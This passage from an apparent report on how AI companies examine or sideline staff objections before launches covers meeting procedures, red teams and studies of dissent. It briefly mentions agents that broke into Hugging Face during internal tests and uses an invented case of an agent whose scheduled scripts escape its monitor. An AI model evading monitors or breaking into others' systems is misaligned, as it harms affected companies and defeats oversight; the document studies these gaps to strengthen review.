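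Decoupling can happen when staff don't do what a policy requires, which researchers call a gap between policy and practice. For example, a company may promise a safety review before every launch and then let busy teams skip it. Decoupling can also happen when staff follow the policy but it has little effect on the outcome it was meant to improve. This is a gap between means and ends. A team may complete the safety review, for instance, and still ship the same product on the same day, whatever the reviewers find.

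Ali and colleagues draw on work by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, who think gaps between means and ends have become more common. Public pressure for transparency makes skipping a procedure look like a moral failure, so organisations have a reason to carry it out even if nothing comes of it. Bromley and Powell expect this especially where outcomes are hard to measure, as they are in AI safety. The legal scholar Ari Waldman, cited by Ahlawat and colleagues, found something similar in corporate privacy work, where extensive documentation accompanied weak protection.

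An observer can count skipped reviews. Ineffective reviews are harder to spot because their files are complete, but the dates of the review and the release can help identify them. Several of the ethics workers said reviews went well when teams consulted them early in a design. But teams often came to them only after training a model and shortly before deploying it, when any correction had to be rushed. If a company set its release date before the review began, the observer should ask the reviewers what finding would have changed that date.

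Ali and colleagues cite a survey of algorithm auditors, which found that 80% had made at least one recommendation that nobody implemented. But someone may have examined those recommendations and overruled them for good reasons.

The interviews suggest a more mixed picture than critics' common charge of "ethics washing", which implies that companies never meant their ethics teams to work. Some recommendations succeeded because an ethics worker had found an ally on the product team, while similar ones failed elsewhere. Ayesha, a PhD student who had worked at several technology companies, pointed out that her team wouldn't have existed without some support from leadership. When Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". His letter describes difficulty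 in keeping to values rather than insincerity about them, but it isn't evidence about any particular objection because, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he didn't say why he was leaving.

### The objector takes the risk

If no procedure requires anyone to examine an objection, somebody has to keep pressing for that to happen. Ali and colleagues call this the individualisation of risk. Sam said it was risky to be very loud about slowing down because "It was not built into the process". Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He realised that if a serious problem appeared close to a launch, he would have to be the one to tell the team to stop, with nothing to protect him. He added that people in this position are often too junior to make such decisions.

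Ayesha observed that the colleagues most committed to this work tended to come from marginalised groups, partly because they had experienced discrimination themselves. They therefore took more of the risk. Some interviewees felt that even talking to a researcher was dangerous, and four of the 25 refused to let Ali record them.

This leaves a company with too few objections, even when its staff are rational and well-meaning. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that a release has a flaw that would cost the company $10 million, and a $20,000 check would find it. The check saves an expected $500,000, which is 25 times its cost. But the engineer expects that, 19 times out of 20, colleagues will remember them for holding up a launch over nothing. If the check does find the flaw, few people will be grateful for long, because the disaster never happens.

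Where this is the cause, whether an objection is examined depends on one person's persistence. The hospital software engineer who told his manager to write him up or fire him got his objection examined, but it would probably have been set aside if he had been on holiday that week. An observer can ask what would have happened to an objection if its author had raised it only once, in writing.

### How managers respond to criticism

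Some managers react to the person who objects without considering the objection. In three studies reported in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), the management researcher Ethan Burris compared managers' reactions to "challenging" voice, which seeks to change how things are done, and "supportive" voice, which seeks to preserve them. Managers rated employees who spoke up in more challenging ways as worse performers and endorsed their ideas less. They also saw these employees as more threatening and less loyal, which helped explain the difference.

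An objection to a launch is almost always challenging in this sense. Part of the reaction Burris found may be reasonable, because changing a plan usually takes more work than keeping it, and managers should expect better arguments for a change. That could justify a cool response to the idea, but hardly a lower opinion of the employee's performance. Burris didn't study AI safety, and a manager who dislikes an objection can still have someone check it. The findings therefore show a pressure against examining objections but don't measure its effect.

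This pressure may be present when people respond to an objection by describing the objector ("she's always negative about this team") instead of addressing the claim. Another sign is that they receive the same point better when someone closer to the manager makes it.

Other managers ask for objections and then do nothing with them. In *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting*, De Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012) use the term "pseudo voice" for an opportunity to speak offered by a manager who doesn't intend to consider what people say. They found that employees who believed their managers were doing this spoke up less, and that their groups had more conflict. So a manager who invites views for the sake of appearances can leave the team worse informed than before.

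The employees were judging their managers' intentions and could have been wrong. A manager who considers a suggestion carefully but never reports back may look to them like a cynical one who dismissed it, and may do the same damage. This is another reason to reply to objectors.

It is usually easier to find out what could still be changed when a manager asked for comments than what the manager intended. In the invented launch review, the chair asked for concerns the evening before the release. If the company had already told customers the date and nobody could move it, the request was close to pseudo voice, even if the chair meant well.

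### Getting used to a warning

Normalisation of deviance differs from the other causes because the organisation does examine the problem, often several times. Diane Vaughan used the term for what she found at NASA in the years before *Challenger*, when the agency repeatedly examined leaking booster joints and came to accept them.

1. A signal of possible danger appeared, such as a damaged O-ring.
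2. Engineers and managers officially acknowledged that the risk had increased.
3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew, and its safe return became part of the evidence the next time a signal appeared.

People followed the rules at each step, so there was no obvious moment when someone should have refused. The warning signals were also easy to discount. Vaughan describes some as mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by several without. Others were weak, and some became so routine that they no longer alarmed people.

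The mistake lies partly in how much a safe result proves. If every flight has the same chance p of disaster, the chance of n safe flights in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last launch. With a 4% risk of disaster on each flight, there would have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights. Even a 12% risk would have produced that record about one time in 20. The record was therefore evidence against very large risks, but it didn't rule out smaller ones that nobody would knowingly accept with a crew on board.

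People sometimes learn that a warning is harmless, and continuing to treat it as an emergency would be wasteful. But learning this requires working out why the warning is harmless, not just noticing that nothing bad has happened yet. An observer can check whether a group has done this by comparing its successive justifications. If the group keeps relaxing its limit mainly because nothing went wrong under the previous one, it is probably normalising the problem.

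OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June that the agents' run didn't need to stop. Their advice could have been an early stage of normalisation, or just as easily a misjudgement by people seeing the behaviour for the first time.

### The dissenter everyone expects

Groups can get used to a person who objects in the same way. James Thomson worked on East Asia policy at the State Department and the White House in the 1960s. His April 1968 article in The Atlantic, *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, gave the "domestication of dissenters" as one explanation. When George Ball, the under secretary of state, began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become their in-house critic. They asked him to make his case from time to time, while the escalation continued. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good about having fought for what was right, and that the others felt good about having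 heard him out.

Bill Moyers, an aide to President Lyndon Johnson, received similar treatment. Thomson writes that when Moyers arrived at a meeting, Johnson would greet him with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The nickname was friendly, and everyone who heard it knew what Moyers was about to say and roughly how much weight to give it.

Discounting a frequent objector has some logic. By Bayes' rule, if a colleague would object to a launch whether or not it was dangerous, the fact that they objected is almost no evidence of danger. But their reasons may be new, and someone can check those without deciding how often the colleague is right. For example, a person who opposed the last six launches may be the first to notice that the seventh model's test logs are missing.

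Thomson also explained why dissenters accept this role. Officials kept quiet on one issue to remain influential on the next, a habit he called the "effectiveness trap". The AI company employees who told Gladstone AI that they expected to lose influence by going public faced much the same choice. Keeping quiet can be sensible on any single occasion, but someone who does it every time never uses the influence they have kept.

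Thomson was a participant who had come to oppose the war, and others might describe Ball's treatment more favourably. Johnson gave Ball part of a long meeting on 21 July 1965 to argue against sending more troops, and the other advisers answered him. Ball's objection may therefore have been overruled, as this report defines the term, so having a standing dissenter doesn't prove that an organisation's debate is a sham.

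It is a bad sign if colleagues can recite a dissenter's general position but not the dissenter's latest reason for it. An observer can check by asking two or three of them separately what the dissenter said at the last meeting and how others answered.

### The next launch

People leaving AI companies describe time pressure more directly than any other cause. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, published *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). That averages at least one launch every three and a half months. Robinson wrote that as OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", it fails to take the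 care he believes is needed.

Much of Robinson's criticism concerns "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. A good argument for this approach is that internal tests cannot fully settle some objections, because they depend on how millions of people will use a system. A company that waited for certainty would also learn more slowly what can go wrong.

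Robinson replied that iterative deployment "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wants safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. Iterative deployment postpones part of the examination until after the decision has taken effect. That may be tolerable for a chatbot that flatters people, because OpenAI could withdraw it within days, though some users may already have acted on bad advice. It is much harder to defend for agents that may break into another company's systems.

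An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI did halt some internal activities in August over cybersecurity concerns, which gives the claim some support. But Robinson's complaint was about how much care the company takes from one launch to the next. The two statements could both be true, because a company can stop for its most alarming result and still examine less alarming ones too hastily.

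His job gave him an unusually good view of the launch process, but he was one person arguing publicly for change, and other employees may see the same launches differently. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She said in a public statement that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons acting without human authorisation had needed more deliberation than they got. According to Gizmodo, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Kalinowski also wrote that she had "deep respect for Sam and the team", which suggests that an objector can think a decision was rushed without believing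 that anyone acted in bad faith.

More employees have voiced worries since then. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) describes researchers who think the leading companies are racing to build more capable and autonomous systems while safety falls behind. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believe the companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely, and that some think the companies should stop training new ones. Several employees of frontier AI companies felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, and some feared that executives would put profits first.

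In response, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

The article shows that staff at both companies are raising and debating objections, which is healthier than silence. It doesn't establish how many of those objections anyone has examined. "Out of touch" could mean that executives haven't seen the worrying results, or that they have seen them and disagree about what they mean. They have failed to examine the evidence only in the first case. Asking an executive to describe the most worrying recent result, without notes, would help show which is true.

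Mills also reports a debate about keeping the strongest models for internal use. Doing so would answer an objection to releasing a model but not to running it. Anthropic's spokesperson made the same point: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The agents that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing internal tests at the time.

Time pressure is easier to measure than most of the other causes. An auditor can sort objections by how long before launch people raised them. If the company examines most of those raised six weeks ahead but few of those raised in the final week, lack of time is a good explanation. If it examines few from either period, there is another cause.

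### Owners who move on

If an objection takes a month to examine, someone has to stay responsible for it for that month. Ali and colleagues found that frequent reorganisations made this difficult. One intern, James, had three bosses in three months and couldn't get the institutional knowledge he needed to avoid repeating earlier projects. Ethics workers also relied heavily on personal relationships with product teams, which each reorganisation could break up.

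OpenAI's safety leadership changed in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, after less than a year; Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; and Joshua Achiam, who led mission alignment. Sandhini Agarwal, who led AI safety teams, left in July. There was also a dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

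So many departures and structural changes at OpenAI make it worth checking who took over each open objection. If the recorded owner left in July and nobody can name a successor, probably nobody is handling the objection now. The changes alone don't show that OpenAI lost track of an objection, since people leave companies for many reasons and a new structure may be better than the old one.

### Are leaders just setting priorities?

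An executive might reply that the company hears more objections than it can examine and has to choose among them. A director whom Ali and colleagues call Siva, at a large technology company, made part of this case. He had never consulted the company's fairness team, and he argued that small teams couldn't keep auditing every product. Each product team had its own standards, and the company reviewed launches.

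An organisation may leave objections unexamined because it lacks the staff time. Suppose staff raise 60 objections a quarter and each takes four person-days to examine. Examining them all would take 240 person-days. If the organisation has only 120, it can examine at most 30 objections and has to set the rest aside, which doesn't by itself show that anyone behaved badly.

The limit of one half depends on every objection taking the same time. Suppose instead that 40 of them take one day each and 20 take ten days each, which still averages four. The company could examine all 40 short ones and eight of the long ones, or 48 out of 60. Its statistics would look excellent, but 12 of the 20 objections that need serious work would remain untouched. A better way to choose is to estimate, for each objection,

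value per day = P(objection is right) × P(check finds the problem, if it is right) × harm avoided ÷ days needed

Suppose an objection has a 2% chance of being right about a $10 million harm and takes four days to check. If the check is certain to find any problem, it is worth $50,000 a day. On the same assumption, checking an objection that has an even chance of being right about a $20,000 harm and takes half a day is worth $20,000 a day. The company should start with the first objection, even though it is almost certainly wrong. Low probability is therefore a poor reason to skip an objection unless someone has also considered how bad the harm would be.

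These estimates take time too. Spending half a day on each of the 60 objections uses 30 person-days and leaves enough for 22 full examinations. Suppose six of the 60 are both serious and correct. Without screening, examining 30 at random would catch three of them on average. Screening does better only if the 22 chosen include more than three of the six. A knowledgeable reader could probably manage that, but a hurried one might not.

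Siva's argument is less convincing than the arithmetic. If a small central team can't examine everything, product teams can do some of the work, but then someone has to check that they do it. Siva credited good management for how rarely ethical problems surfaced, but they may also have surfaced rarely because nobody was looking for them. Academics had publicly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias several times, including in Siva's part of the business.

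Reasonable triage and neglect both leave objections unexamined, but they should leave different evidence.

| Evidence | Triage | Neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Unexamined objections | Someone listed them and gave a reason for leaving each one | Nobody can say how many there are |
| Basis for choosing | Likely harm, the chance that the objection is right and the cost of checking | Who raised it, or whether the answer might delay the launch |
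| Reply to the objector | "We haven't examined this, and here is why" | "Thanks, that's a good point" |
| What the decision-maker knew | Which risks remained unexamined | That there were no open concerns |
| Objections lower down the list | Someone checks a few at random to see whether the ranking works | Nobody looks at them again |

An auditor can also test the choices statistically. Suppose outside experts read the 60 objections, without knowing which ones the company examined, and judge 20 of them severe. A company that picked 30 at random would examine 10 of the severe ones on average, and one that prioritised by severity should examine many more. If the company examined only six, chance is a poor explanation, because random picking would produce six or fewer only about 3% of the time. The company may have had a good reason, such as severe objections taking longer to check, but it should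 be able to show it.

The shortage of person-days results partly from the company's own decisions. Only 120 are available, and a quarter has about 60 working days, so two more full-time employees would supply the missing 120. People who can examine an objection to a frontier model are scarce, and new hires would need time to become useful. But the company also chooses how many models to launch each quarter, and with fewer launches the same staff would have fewer objections to examine and more time for each.

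## Meeting practices that get an objection examined

The chair of a meeting can change how the group handles an objection, although a single meeting can't do much about launch targets or reorganisations. The seven-step procedure below suits any meeting that is about to decide something about an AI system, and it makes the outcome depend less on how persistent the objector is. Research supports some of the steps, and the others guard against failures in the cases already described, but no experiment appears to have tested all seven together.

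### The procedure

1. Collect objections in writing before the discussion. Everyone with a part in the decision sends the chair the best reason they know against the plan, or writes "none". This brings out facts that only one person knows, and it preserves early disagreement, which helped the 135 groups that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied. The chair should read out the list before giving an opinion, because Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), in *Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making*, report that groups with a directive leader look for information in a more one-sided way. The cost is perhaps 15 minutes per person, mostly spent reading. Usually this step fails because the plan arrives an hour before the meeting and everyone writes "none".

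2. Restate each objection until its author accepts the wording. Someone else should do the restating, with the words where everyone can see them. It takes a few minutes and can feel pedantic, but a group that skips it may spend a week testing the wrong claim. The commonest failure is a softened version that the author accepts out of politeness. "What does that leave out?" is probably a better question than "Is that right?", because adding a detail is easier than telling the chair they are wrong.

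3. Say what evidence would settle it. Before anyone looks, the group agrees which result would support the objection, which would count against it, and what it will do in each case. This takes hard thought, and some objections have no decisive test in the time available. The group can then name a result that would at least make the worry more or less likely. Teams tend to choose whichever test they already have, as when OpenAI let an A/B test outweigh its testers' unease about a flattering model. The author should therefore agree that the test could prove them right.

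4. Name an owner and a date. The owner has to be one person, not "the monitoring team". That person's other work will slip, so their manager has to agree to this in advance. Otherwise the minutes will contain a name, but the owner will have no time to do the check.

5. State whether the decision waits. The chair says yes or no. Waiting may cost money and annoy customers. If the decision goes ahead first, a named person with the authority to do so accepts the risk, and the group notes how it could undo the decision. "Let's pick that up after launch" is the typical failure, because the group has then decided not to wait without discussing it.

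6. Record the answer. The owner writes down the result, the decision-maker adds the decision and the reasons, and the chair sends both to the objector. Even a rejection is useful if it comes with reasons, as Satterstrom, Vogus and colleagues (2024), in *Voice is not enough*, point out, because the person can then decide whether to stop, try a different idea or keep pushing. Writing the record takes about ten minutes, though company lawyers may dislike having a list of known risks that a court could ask to see. It goes wrong when someone writes it weeks later, knowing how the launch turned out.

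7. Set a condition for reopening. Until the condition is met, the group can refer anyone who repeats the objection to the recorded answer. Somebody has to watch for the condition, which is why "if new information emerges" seldom works. An event that already needs a sign-off, such as a new version of the model, is much harder to miss.

The record should be written promptly because memory changes fast. *'I would not have done that'* (Sawa, Cremer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 500 people in total, in which people selectively forgot their unsuccessful guesses within minutes. When reconstructing a past decision, they mixed what they remembered with what they would decide now. After a bad launch, meeting participants may sincerely remember doubts they never had.

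The wording of the owner's task may also affect what they look for. In *Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups*, Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2008) offered 41 groups of three like-minded students ten articles, five on each side of a question. Groups that expected to write a justification of their view asked for about 1.5 more supporting articles than opposing ones. Groups that expected to rebut counterarguments asked for roughly equal numbers. A chair should therefore ask the owner to prepare to answer the objector's best points, rather than to "write up why we're comfortable".

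Rewording the task made no difference when 44 groups of trainee naval sergeants considered whether Germany should have a professional army. A further experiment suggested that confidence was the reason, because highly confident groups preferred articles that supported their view whichever task they expected. Someone who is already sure of the answer is therefore a poor choice to own an objection.

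### The invented launch review, replayed

Suppose the company with the unmonitored scripts had used this procedure, with the review at 3 p.m. on Wednesday and the agent's release planned for 9 a.m. on Thursday. By noon on Wednesday, the chair would have had six replies, five of them "none" and one from the researcher saying that the monitor doesn't cover what scheduled scripts do.

The chair restates this as a concern about monitoring coverage. The researcher replies that this is too broad, and they agree on a narrower sentence. When the engineer brings up the new dashboard, the chair asks whether it would show a scheduled script, and the engineer says no. The product manager asks whether anyone has seen the agent do harm this way. Nobody has looked, so the chair adds a search of the test machines to the list of checks. The engineer offers to run the test, but the engineer built the monitor,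 so a colleague from the infrastructure team takes responsibility for the test instead.

| Decision record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision under review | Release the agent on Thursday at 9 a.m. |
| Objection, as the researcher accepted it | "The monitor doesn't read scripts that the agent saves to run later, so a harmful one would run without an alert." |
| What would settle it | Schedule a fake harmful script in each of the three ways the agent can do so. If any runs without an alert, the objection is right, and we won't release the agent with scheduling on. |
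| Also check | Search the test machines for scripts the agent has already saved |
| Owner and deadline | Infrastructure engineer, Wednesday, 9 p.m. |
| Does the decision wait? | Yes |
| Result | No alert in any of the three tests. The search found 11 saved scripts, all harmless. |
| Answer | Objection accepted. We switched scheduling off, confirmed that the agent could no longer save scripts, and released it on Thursday at 2 p.m. |
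| Sent to the researcher | Thursday, 10 a.m., before the release |
| Reopen if | Anyone proposes switching scheduling back on |

The release went out five hours late and without a feature that some customers wanted. The product manager may still think this was a bad trade, since all 11 scripts were harmless. If the chair had seen the results, agreed with the product manager, and given reasons for releasing the agent on time with scheduling on, the company would have overruled the objection rather than sidelined it, as it did in the original meeting.

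### Which objections need the full procedure

Most objections don't need all seven steps, because someone can answer them on the spot or the harm would be small and easy to repair. Using the steps for every doubt could bring the team's work to a halt, and people would start filling in the record without thinking.

The full procedure is worth using when nobody can settle the objection during the meeting and the decision would cause serious harm or be hard to reverse if the objection is right. The scheduled scripts qualify because a harmful one could run on a customer's computer before the company withdrew the agent. For other objections, a line in the minutes is enough, giving the answer or saying that nobody has checked.

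If 15 of the 60 objections in the earlier staffing example met the threshold, examining them at four person-days each would use half of the 120 person-days available.

Whether the decision should wait is a separate question. If the check would reliably find the problem, waiting is worthwhile when

P(objection is right) × harm that waiting would prevent > cost of the delay

Suppose an objection has a 10% chance of being right, the release could do $2 million of damage before anyone noticed, and a day's delay costs $50,000. Waiting prevents an expected loss of $200,000, so the company should wait. If it could withdraw the system quickly enough to limit the damage to $100,000, the expected loss would be $10,000, and the company could reasonably release the system while the owner ran the check.

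The people most eager to launch will tend to think an objection falls below the threshold, so the objector should be able to ask for the full procedure. A chair who refuses should write down why.

### Keeping a rejected suggestion alive

An objection that is rejected once may deserve another hearing later. Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno, in *The Voice Cultivation Process* (2021), followed a healthcare team from several professions for 31 months and tracked 208 ideas that members raised with people who had more authority. Most were rejected at the time, but 49 that had apparently been rejected for good were later put into practice. Colleagues had revived them, sometimes after the person who first raised the idea had left the team or given up.

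According to Satterstrom and colleagues, people rejected ideas for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the ideas. Some listeners didn't understand the speaker's work, or thought an idea didn't fit the organisation's priorities. Others didn't want to give up tasks they regarded as theirs, or take on new ones.

The researchers later turned the colleagues' tactics into advice for managers. The simplest is amplifying, which means repeating someone's idea publicly and crediting them. The podcast Leadership Today describes the other four:

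- Developing: asking questions that make the idea clearer.
- Legitimising: pointing to somewhere it has worked.
- Exemplifying: trying it on a small scale and reporting what happened.
- Issue-raising: naming its weaknesses so that people can deal with them.

Issue-raising supports a colleague's idea by naming specific weaknesses that its allies can then fix. *How Best Teams Keep Good Ideas Alive* (2022) reports that the surest way to kill an idea was to name none. "Interesting, thanks" may therefore do an objection more damage than "That test would take three weeks". Exemplifying suits technical objections well. In the original launch review, a colleague could have scheduled one fake script on a spare machine and brought the result to the next meeting.

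This was one team, and most of its ideas were probably suggestions for improvement rather than warnings. The revived ideas took between 41 and 74 weeks to reach implementation. At the pace of OpenAI's frontier launches during David Robinson's time there, three to five models would have come out in that time. Persistence can help with a weakness that recurs in every launch, such as a gap in monitoring, but it's too slow for an objection to a release due that week.

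### An assigned critic and a real one

If every written reply is "none", the chair may be tempted to appoint a critic. The Catholic Church appointed a devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood from 1587 to 1983. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes two experiments in which the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared appointed critics with people who really disagreed.

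In the first, four people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All of them favoured a low sum. They did not know that the experimenters had written every message they saw from the others. Some participants saw one of the others argue for a high sum, and learned either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical. Afterwards, participants who faced a real dissenter generally listed more thoughts of their own, and their thoughts covered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their original position.

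*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that real dissent led participants to suggest more and better solutions to a management problem. A devil's advocate made no significant difference, even when participants knew that the advocate believed the assigned position. In the other two devil's advocate conditions, participants knew that the advocate disagreed with the position or didn't know either way. An accomplice typed the same script in every condition.

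Nemeth's explanation is that people engage differently with a critic who is playing a role. They can't persuade the critic, and they don't see someone risking disapproval for a belief. They can therefore spend the discussion finding answers that support their own side. They may leave more confident because they have practised defending the plan and feel they have heard the case against it. President Johnson's advisers may have felt something similar after listening to George Ball.

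This is also a reason not to begin a real objection with "Just to play devil's advocate". The phrase makes disagreement more comfortable, but it encourages colleagues to treat the objection as an exercise.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied whether groups seek information that might prove them wrong. They put 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement reduced groups' bias towards information that supported their choice more than devil's advocacy did, and differences in confidence helped to explain the effect.

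An appointed critic can still be better than none. Frey and Schulz-Hardt report that devil's advocacy reduced this bias, though by less than real disagreement did. Schwenk's 1990 review, as summarised by De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, reports an experiment with 25 groups in which devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than a method built around two opposing plans, but the groups using devil's advocacy took longer to plan.

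Nemeth measured thoughts and solutions, and Schulz-Hardt measured what groups chose to read, so neither showed how often a real dissenter leads a group to the right decision. Still, a chair should look for someone with real doubts before assigning anyone to play devil's advocate. The chair could start by asking the people who will have to run the system after launch.

### The premortem

A premortem makes criticising the plan a task for the whole team. Everyone imagines that the plan has already failed badly and writes down reasons why. They then take turns reading out one reason each until the lists run out. Klein recommends the practice in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) as a way to make it safer for people with doubts to speak up. In one of Klein's examples, retold in Collins's *The premortem*, someone who had been silent until then said that a military planning tool wouldn't run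 efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem on 178 university students, who assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Collins reports that imagining failure lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing the plan's pros and cons or its cons alone. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group.

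Lower confidence is only an improvement if people were too confident. If a plan has an 80% chance of working and a premortem lowers the team's estimate from 80% to 60%, the estimate has become less accurate. The confidence ratings also don't measure whether the students would have made a better decision about the lockdown. Their confidence may have risen later because the solutions were good, or only because proposing them was reassuring. A launch team could feel thorough after listing 20 ways to fail and still release the product unchanged.

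*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced people's confidence but made no difference to whether they acted to improve their results. They also led people to blame their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck. These people were working alone on personal tasks, so a team reviewing a shared plan might behave differently.

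Two studies of teams are more encouraging. Gallop and Bischoff (2016), whose experiment Collins also describes, gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Teams had 45 minutes to find risks and suggest changes. Judges rated the results without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible than brainstorming teams did, and were better at finding the risks that had been unexpected in the real project.

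Peabody's thesis *Improving Planning* (2017) went further and measured how well people carried out their plans. Teams drawn from 52 army cadets completed six field exercises, half of them after a premortem and half after a standard military review of the plan. After a premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls and fixated less, and planning took no longer.

The evidence that premortems help people find problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lead to sound decisions. A premortem is a good way to do the first step of the procedure, especially when everyone has written "none", but someone still needs to be responsible for each serious reason on the list.

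### Language models as dissenters

People who regularly play devil's advocate can become disliked or isolated, and may argue weakly for points they don't believe, according to research summarised in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026). Several researchers have tried giving the role to a language model because it doesn't face the social risks that a colleague would.

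Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates by text chat. As in Stasser and Titus's experiment, each person had some facts that the others lacked. In two-thirds of the groups, a model followed the conversation and sometimes summarised it, prompted a quiet member or argued for an alternative when agreement came too quickly. The model didn't know the facts about the candidates or which one was best. Of the groups with the model, 57% agreed on the best candidate, compared with 33% of those without it. The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each person privately.

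That is a large improvement, but the experiment can't show how much of it came from the dissent, because the model also summarised and prompted, which a human chair could do. Groups that shared a model revealed on average 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, against 1.7 for groups without one, so most of those facts still went unmentioned.

Strangers choosing an imaginary candidate also have no boss to worry about. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) put 96 people into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The roles gave the junior a different preference from the seniors, and the juniors believed that the seniors could award or withhold a bonus. Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments.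 In the others, the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinion. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) had proposed this design to spare people from having to confront a majority directly.

The relay backfired by making juniors feel less safe to disagree. Their average rating for psychological safety on a seven-point scale was 4.3 without AI and 3.2 with the relay. Their satisfaction with the process also fell, from 3.8 to 2.9. One junior had expected the AI to get the opinion more recognition and felt intimidated when it didn't. A senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This fits Nemeth's account, since the seniors saw no person who believed the message. The junior had to watch them dismiss it without being able to defend it openly.

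Juniors were more satisfied, averaging 4.9, when the model posted only its own counterarguments. A junior in an earlier trial, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), had said something similar: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But the juniors in the larger experiment did not report significantly more influence, and across all the discussions the final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Only about a dozen juniors tried each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on influence. There was also no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the groups decided well.

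In a launch review, the safer uses of a model are to prompt people who haven't spoken and to suggest tests that could settle an objection. If the model produces a new objection, someone at the meeting should adopt it as their own before it goes on the list. Otherwise nobody can say whether a restatement of the objection is accurate, or notice that an answer to it has missed the point.

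## Red teams and outside reviewers

If nobody in a meeting doubts the plan, the chair can bring in people to find fault with it. AI companies do this in several ways and tend to call all of them red teaming or independent review. An objector needs to know which kind took place, because reviewers normally examine only the questions they were assigned.

### What each kind of reviewer can examine

Some red teams attack a system, for example by trying to make a chatbot give dangerous advice or to get an agent past its monitor, and report what worked. Others take a plan, such as a proposed launch, and make the best case for changing or cancelling it.

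A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers read it to check whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

In the invented launch review, an attacker could have scheduled a fake harmful script and found the gap in the monitoring within an hour. Someone arguing against the plan could have asked why the agent needed to schedule scripts at all. A safety-case reviewer might have questioned whether the sentence "The monitor reads every command the agent runs" was true of commands that run later.

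| Kind of review | An objection it can examine | An objection it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a system | "The agent can get past the monitor" | "We shouldn't give an agent this much access" |
| Arguing against a plan | "We can't undo this release if it goes wrong" | A software flaw that only testing would reveal |
| Reviewing a safety case | "These tests don't show that the model is honest" | A danger that the company left out of the case and the reviewer doesn't think of |

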